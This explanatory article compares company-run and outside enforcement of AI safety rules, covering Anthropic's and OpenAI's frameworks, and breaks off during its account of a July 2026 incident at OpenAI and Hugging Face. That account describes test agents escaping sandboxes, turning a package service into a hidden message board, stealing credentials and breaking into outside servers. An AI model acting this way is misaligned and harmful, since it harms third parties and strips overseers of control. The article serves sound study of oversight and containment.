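# Internal and external enforcement of safety rules for autonomous AI research

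## Who makes and enforces safety rules in AI research

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent told to fix a bug will read the code, change it, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, sometimes for hours. The companies that build agents use them long before customers do. For years these companies wrote the safety rules for this early use themselves, checked whether anyone followed them, and decided when to waive them. Governments and outside researchers have become more involved since 2023, though few of them can force a company to do anything.

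Outsiders have looked most closely at two companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### What companies do with agents before release

A company trains a model partly by giving it many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the model so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. Each such period of adjustment is called a training run. Evaluations, conducted during and after training, test what a model can do or tends to do. Companies also use agents for their own engineering and research, such as writing code, running experiments, and looking for security holes.

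This last use is already extensive. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding vulnerabilities. They did much worse at tasks that call for strategic judgment or stealth.

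Much of the training and testing happens in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud, which carry out the actions a model wants to take and restrict what code it can run. Some sandboxes are less isolated than others. An agent that writes software needs to install other people's software packages, so OpenAI let sandboxed agents fetch them through an internal service, and it deliberately gave some tasks internet access. The agents need these connections to do their work, but they could also try to exploit them.

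Some of the models in these sandboxes are internal-only research models, which a company trains and uses for research and does not intend to release. One of these was the main model behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How research differs from a public product

The strongest systems exist first inside the companies that build them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term internal deployment for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expected internal deployment to grow because a system that speeds up AI research may be more valuable to its owner to use than to sell, since it helps the owner build the next one sooner. Some systems might therefore never be released.

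Models used inside the company also work under looser restrictions. A public chatbot cannot run code on its maker's servers. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal research system may read the company's private code, write to experimental code and start training runs. Staff also often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies accept this because the users are employees, not anonymous strangers. That is a reasonable response to the risk of misuse by people, but it does little about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend, because a model can be misaligned even when its user is trustworthy.

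Evaluators have a separate reason to remove safeguards, which is to measure what a model can do without them. Public models usually run behind classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. A test with the filter on measures the model and the filter together, so a good filter can hide how capable the model is. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July incident that it runs cybersecurity evaluations without the production classifiers to estimate a model's maximum ability, then uses the result to design the release safeguards. According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed open internet access, because a capable human attacker would have it.

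Testing a model without its filter makes sense as measurement, because a company that tested only the filtered model would not know what the model could do if the filter failed. But this means that a model with its full capabilities, sometimes one nobody outside the company has heard of, has fewer barriers around it during the test than it would as a product.

Outsiders see very little of how AI companies use their systems internally. A public product generates user complaints, studies by researchers, press coverage and attention from competitors. Internal use generates none of these, and information leaves the company when the company chooses to release it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with the nuclear and drug industries, where official scrutiny starts before a product reaches the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, with real-time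 access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

The comparison is limited, according to the same paper, because a reactor or a drug has stable boundaries, while an internal AI system may call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs that alter its successors. Inspecting one model once therefore captures only part of the risk. Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies used internal systems with minimal scrutiny, but added that no public evidence pointed either way.

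### Preventing, detecting and responding

A safeguard is any measure meant to keep an agent within its permitted actions. A system of safeguards has to prevent breaches, detect those that happen anyway, and respond to them. For example, a pharmacy keeps morphine in a locked cabinet to prevent theft and counts the ampoules at closing time to detect it. If the count is short, the manager changes the lock, takes back the keys and calls the police.

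Preventive measures for agents include sandboxes, limits on internet access, required human approval for certain actions, and training that makes a model less inclined to overstep. Monitors are used to detect unwanted behaviour. Some check network traffic for unusual activity, while chain-of-thought monitoring automatically scans the reasoning a model writes before it acts. METR judged chain-of-thought monitoring likely to work on the models of early 2026, because they relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and found that monitors in real use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. The monitors varied in quality, and a determined adversary could disable or fool them. When a problem is found, staff may stop the run, cancel credentials the agent has obtained, isolate the model and warn anyone affected.

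A monitor that reads an AI agent's logs the next morning can reveal a violation but not undo it, while one that reads them as the agent works can block the next step. An alert has no effect until someone with the authority to act understands what it means.

OpenAI concluded after July that each of the three tasks needs several overlapping controls that are independent of one another. Independence makes it less likely that all the controls fail together. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together one time in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10). If all three depend on the same password, anyone who obtains it can defeat them all, and the real figure may be close to one in ten. Even one in a thousand is too optimistic because it assumes that failures are accidents, while an agent that is stuck on a task may search for the weak point and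 try again each time it fails.

AISI holds that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within its boundaries. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argued in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing exclusively on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be far more capable within six months and, if their motives stay the same, will look for whatever holes remain. The two positions are compatible. Containment has to work today because nobody can vouch for a model's motives, but for models that are better at finding holes than the people containing them, it has to be combined with changing what the models try to do.

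### Enforcement and review

In internal enforcement, the organisation that runs the research applies the rules through its own staff, monitors and board. Companies commonly start from a safety framework, a published policy that states which risks the company tests for and what it will do at set levels of risk. Insiders know the systems, see the logs, and can stop a run within minutes. But stopping a run loses them time against competitors, and the people who find a rule inconvenient may work alongside the people who can change it. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

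External review is examination by an outside body that can report its findings but cannot compel changes. METR, which does this work, is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free model access from them. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* says Redwood introduced the field of "AI control", the design of safeguards that hold even if a model is working against them.

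AISI also belongs in this group, although it is a government body. Sunak's government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) specified that it "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observed in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that, three years on, it still had no legal power to make companies share their models and relied on their goodwill. The Star reported that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model named Mythos from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws across global networks, and that AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive access. AISI's findings came out six days after the announcement, but Anthropic could have refused it access.

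A reviewer, however expert, can enforce safety rules only if it has the power to compel companies to follow them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with four companies, states that any company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report, and could redact material about itself. The companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR also acknowledged that its work relies on good relations with companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. A reviewer in that position can find and accurately describe a serious breach but cannot make the company stop the work.

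One argument for keeping reviewers powerless is that a company may show more to a reviewer it has invited than to an inspector. The pilot lends this some support, since METR received raw chains of thought and direct use of the companies' most capable internal models. On Kwon and Casper's reading, California's 2025 transparency law requires confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data. METR therefore saw more than the law requires companies to show the state, even though the state had some power and METR had none. But the argument fails when a company declines a review or ends it because the findings are awkward. Cotra, whose own organisation works by invitation, told Axios that the solution requires rules "that are enforced uniformly and fairly".

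External enforcement comes from an outside body, such as a regulator or a court, with legal power to compel, stop or punish. Its typical weakness is that the outside body lacks information. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee companies but can only compel it through oversight. A US federal bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a system used only inside a company. One remedy is to combine technical expertise and legal power in one body. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, proposed in July 2026 a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear, according to MLex's *UK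 AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Labels such as "independent oversight" cover very different arrangements. Five questions bring out the differences, and the usual answers run as follows.

| Question | Internal enforcement | External review | External enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The company | Usually the company; the reviewer negotiates its own access | A legislature or regulator |
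| Who can see whether it is kept? | Staff and the company's monitors | The reviewer, as far as the company agrees | The authority, as far as the law entitles it |
| Who can stop the work? | The company | The company | A regulator or court, where the law allows |
| Who can publish? | The company | The reviewer, often after redactions | The authority or court, within limits on confidentiality |
| What does a breach cost? | Whatever the company decides | Reputation | Fines, damages or orders |

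Real cases do not always fit neatly into the table. A law may only require a company to write and follow a policy, so the company writes the rule and the state punishes violations. Whoever writes a rule can generally also waive it, and a company can waive its own rule without leaving any record outside the company.

Outside bodies also differ in how much they can see. An embedded evaluator, who is employed by an outside body but works inside the company with access close to an employee's, may see a monitor fail on the day it fails. A regulator who reads a quarterly summary learns only what the company chose to include. An outside body's freedom to publish also depends on the detailed terms of its contract, especially any redaction right, which lets the company remove material from the published report. A narrow redaction right protects trade secrets and security details, but a broad one can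 let the company remove the finding itself.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, arrives at much the same list by identifying ten gaps in the country's approach. These include statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, controls on internal deployment and training, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop, and liability. Most of the gaps concern whether outsiders can see what a company is doing, stop it, or impose consequences. A company's own policy applies only to that company. If no law or contract makes the policy binding, a company that breaks it owes nothing to anyone, and the only penalty is embarrassment if other people find out.

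## Company safety policies at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Both were voluntary, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, such frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic eight times. The most important changes came in 2026, when the rules had begun to slow the companies down or seemed likely to.

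### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The company therefore has to define the dangerous ability, test for it, list the protections, and choose who decides whether they are good enough and who may rewrite the rules.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical degree make such weapons, and the higher one if it can do the work of the few specialists who can design new ones. The third covers models that a company relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers models that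 automate research, especially AI research.

The research threshold shows how hard it is to write such a rule precisely. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

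In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose progress without AI tools would have fallen to threefold a year and the tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed compared with progress without them, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants to use the rule to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

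Testing has also come to depend more on judgment. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic ran tests that it had specified in advance. In October 2024 it switched to using the best available evidence to argue that a model is still far enough from each threshold. The change was sensible because fixed tests go out of date quickly, but an argument leaves the company more room for interpretation than a pass mark does. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that confidently ruling out the AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

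Anthropic used to group its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which it applies to the lower weapons threshold, includes filters on dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic still uses the ASL label for existing protections, but it no longer lists in advance what future models will need, because it found such lists "overly rigid".

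Anthropic's own experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose most of the board. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

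Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect but does not have to give advance notice. Nobody outside the company and its trust has a role in the decision.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. OpenAI says the group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

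### Rules for internal use

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Such models include, at a minimum, "any internal models that we are deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic determines between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis of the risks "within 30 days" of that determination.

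The 30 days start when Anthropic itself makes the finding, and the model may have been in use for some time by then. The clause requires Anthropic to publish but not to wait before using the model. If Anthropic starts using a model between two reports, it must explain in the next one how it made the decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This explanation helps readers judge the company's record, but it comes too late to prevent anything.

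In the same document's column of recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic proposes stricter rules. It recommends that a company whose models can automate research have an internal usage policy and controls that stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic does not commit to doing this on its own, but it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

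OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend on a system's capability level. According to a 2025 summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, High capability systems need safeguards before deployment, while "Critical Capability systems require safeguards during development". The Critical rule can therefore apply to a model that is still in training and has no outside users.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critic's assessment, called it "much better" that the 2025 version addressed misalignment during internal use, which the 2023 version had barely covered. But the critic found that OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This complaint is fair, because a company can hardly break a rule that requires adequate safeguards but lets the company decide what is adequate.

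### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safety work fell behind. This promise could cost Anthropic a great deal, and it did not depend on what other companies did. PC Gamer quoted the passage when Anthropic removed it.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry measures "unilaterally".

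Its main reason is a collective action problem, a situation in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

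Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise as a precaution, before keeping it had done any harm. Two weeks earlier, it had written that it was finding it hard to rule out the AI research threshold. Changing a rule before it applies is not improper, and changing it openly is better than breaking it quietly. But people value a promise to pause because they expect it to hold when pausing is difficult, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that point.

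*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long commentary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always called the policy a living document and that versions 1 and 2 included a procedure for changing them. But a reader who relied in 2023 on the commitment to pause would not have taken "living document" to mean that the commitment itself might be dropped.

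Anthropic still promises to delay development under some conditions. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It has not promised to delay in the common case between these two, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive, though it writes that it "would strongly consider" a delay.

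Anthropic reached the research threshold within nine months. On 10 November 2026, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share sale, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this finding on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. METR had just concluded, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that Anthropic's models had plausibly passed the early-warning threshold by July.

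Under the current policy, once a model passes this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if it heavily redacts the Risk Report covering that model, and the conditional promises become relevant. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic would have had to stop if it lacked the required safeguards. It might have had them, but nobody outside the company can now find out how the old rule would have worked in the situation it was written for.

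### Why a promise to pause alone is hard to keep

The example below uses invented numbers to examine Anthropic's argument. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pause until their safeguards catch up. Higher numbers are better for the company, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| Invented payoffs, no rule | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
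| **A continues** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. If A has promised to pause whatever happens, B still does better by continuing, so A gets 0 and B gets 4, and A's shareholders and staff will press it to take the promise back.

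Now suppose a law fines any company that continues, and the fine costs 2.

| Invented payoffs, fine of 2 for continuing | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A continues** | A 2, B 0 | A −1, B −1 |

Each company now does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so both pause and each gets 3. This doesn't require either company to become more virtuous or to trust the other.

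The law works only if it binds both companies. If it applies only to A, then A pauses, B continues, and A's payoff falls back to 0, which is why companies that favour regulation worry about rivals in other countries. The authorities also have to detect violations. If they catch only 40% of them, the expected fine falls to 0.8, and a company that continues while its rival pauses can expect 3.2 instead of the 3 it would get by pausing too. Low detection rates are a realistic worry for work done entirely inside a company.

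Anthropic is trying to get the same result without a law by making conditional promises. If two companies each promise to pause as long as the other does, and each can check that the other has paused, neither gains by breaking the agreement. But checking is difficult, and Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to know whether the conditions apply. OpenAI made a related reservation in April 2025, saying it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

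The weak point of the argument is its choice of numbers. Suppose A takes the danger of a race so seriously that it values the outcome where both continue at −1. Pausing alone, valued at 0, is then better for A even if B continues. Anthropic would reply that pausing alone is worse than 0 because it leaves the most powerful technology to less careful companies. This may be right, but any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument at any level of danger, and most companies probably think they are.

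Both companies now want arrangements closer to those in the second table. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) calls for combining collective action among AI companies with "government interventions that shift incentives".

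### OpenAI's framework in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's safety rules slowed its model development in August 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores a model's attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, and a significant number of jobs involving Astra stayed paused until they could move to more secure systems.

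These were real sacrifices, and no outside authority had ordered them. It is unclear how much the framework contributed. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI tightened its requirements for Astra after deciding on 7 August that the model might be at that level. But OpenAI had also just suffered an embarrassing break-in, and a company without a framework might also have stopped to fix its security. In the payoff table, the break-in had made continuing less attractive.

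OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time OpenAI had given any model that rating. The rating raised the safeguards required for release but did not rule out a release.

The framework had worked less well in July, when monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. This is a general weakness of rules based on thresholds. The company decides how closely to watch a model based on its estimate of the model's abilities, so a model it underestimates gets too little attention.

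OpenAI announced in the August post that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, with help from outside organisations, but gave no date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, offers early guidelines and argues that companies should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would require a check well before release. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release.

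Accounts differed on who was responsible for the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team.

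The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. Separate senior researchers are responsible for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, and all report to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. Constantin was concerned that no single team had an overview of all the risks any more. If OpenAI's description is right, Jain has that overview, but also has all the other duties of a head of safety. The public statements do not settle whether anyone has the time and authority to say that a model's combined risks are too high, which is what matters for enforcement.

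### Whether companies keep their commitments

When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy in October 2024, it published an unusually specific list of four failures of its own. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several answers, and leaving these out can make a model look less capable than it is. In one area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to show the safety margin that the policy required.

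Anthropic judged the risk minimal in all four cases, which seems reasonable for a delay of three days. In two of them, it responded by relaxing the rule. It doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six because rushing made the tests worse, and it replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement because nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. Even with good reasons for these changes, a company that breaks its own rule can always change the rule instead of its behaviour.

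Anthropic has since promised an external review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, and the policy explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so the review would catch a late report but not an inaccurate one submitted on time. Anthropic also grades itself on a public list of safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records, for example, that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target.

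Outside assessments mostly score companies on broader promises than their rules for autonomous AI research. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues graded 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting models from theft. A company that keeps a promise but publishes nothing about it gets the same score as one that ignores the promise, so the scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct.

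Employees may not know either. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, in 2025, "I could never really tell what we had promised". The former employee also said that safety information was so divided between teams that it was unclear who was working on what.

Some published rules do not apply yet. In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control above capability and requires models to accept being shut down. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there will be no compliance to assess before then.

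### The case for and against company rules

Company insiders can respond to an incident before a regulator hears about it. After the July break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed the work to resume one job at a time. Company staff also see material that outsiders do not. Anthropic must show the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously and are free to raise safety concerns in public.

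Company rules are also easy to correct. Readers pointed out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did not make clear whether AI had to double the speed of progress or only the productivity of researchers. Anthropic fixed the wording within six weeks. A legislature might have taken years, and in that time a faulty technical definition can do harm by being too strict or too lax.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that good rules spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible, and OpenAI did publish a framework three months after Anthropic's. Bad examples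 can spread in the same way. "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Zvi wrote after the February change.

The main objection to company rules is that the same few people write them, interpret them and bear the burden of obeying them. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, approves development decisions under it, interprets it and receives complaints about violations. As a check, staff can take a complaint to another executive, and to a board member if it is about the officer. But if all these people decide not to enforce a rule, nobody else can enforce it.

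On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, a public statement called it "not a safe AI company". The main charge was that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, carries leading figures' condemnation of Anthropic on its website, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing.

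The range of signers shows that informed people of very different views distrust the company, but it is weak evidence of how the company's safeguards compare with those of its rivals. The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss, and Amodei addresses it at length in the essay published on 30 November. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but concedes "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit self-improvement, and control the overall pace.

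On the same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, the company had explained why it could not promise to pause alone, but it was now doing so, at least in part. The pause affects customers but does not in itself limit what Anthropic trains or how it uses new models in its own research. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 of its safety framework, from July, as current. The company had not written the pause into the framework, so it can end the pause without changing any rule.

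## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had written the rules for the test, chosen the safeguards, received the warnings and decided to continue. No regulator or outside reviewer was involved until afterwards, so the incident is an unusually clear test of internal enforcement. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR prepared with Redwood Research. Both were published on 26 August.

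### Two months of warnings

OpenAI describes a training run on 8 May in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online. OpenAI had blocked the agent's internet access, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent kept trying, and attempted to get out through Artifactory, the internal service that supplied sandboxed agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, deliberately left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Agents began to find such notes the next day and over time added their own, turning the package service into a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents could all use it without breaking in because OpenAI had given them the same login.

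By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research project created a repository on Hugging Face using access tokens that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no connection between this episode and the July break-in, which happened more than six weeks later.

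On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next warning came the following day, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

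The agents kept their administrator rights for another week, and late on 4 July their heavy use crashed the service. On 5 July, staff investigating the outage found the compromise and took the service offline. They withdrew the shared login, blocked the route the agents had used to become administrators, rebuilt the service, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

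### The break-in and its discovery

Agents regained internet access in the first minutes of 8 July, and OpenAI attributes the new escape to a separate, previously unknown flaw. Later that day the agents set up a new message board. On 10 July one agent found credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's own systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and stored files in someone's account on another service, which OpenAI has not named.

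Hugging Face detected the attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and shut the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify whose model the system used. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff had to use an open-weight model on Hugging Face's own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off filters of this kind for the agents that carried out the attack.

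On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual activity around the package service. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Just over an hour later they controlled a machine that the package service ran on, and they then gained administrator access to a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a second internal-only model from the same family as Astra and reused keys that earlier agents had left behind. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. The agents gained their most serious access to OpenAI's systems during that time. OpenAI says that customer data and products were unaffected.

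On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. By then it had brought in the FBI, according to a Reuters timeline summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had found the break-in, stopped it and told the public without OpenAI's help. Hugging Face was still the better source of information a week later. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

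OpenAI also had trouble accounting for all the copies of its model. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

### How many agents took part

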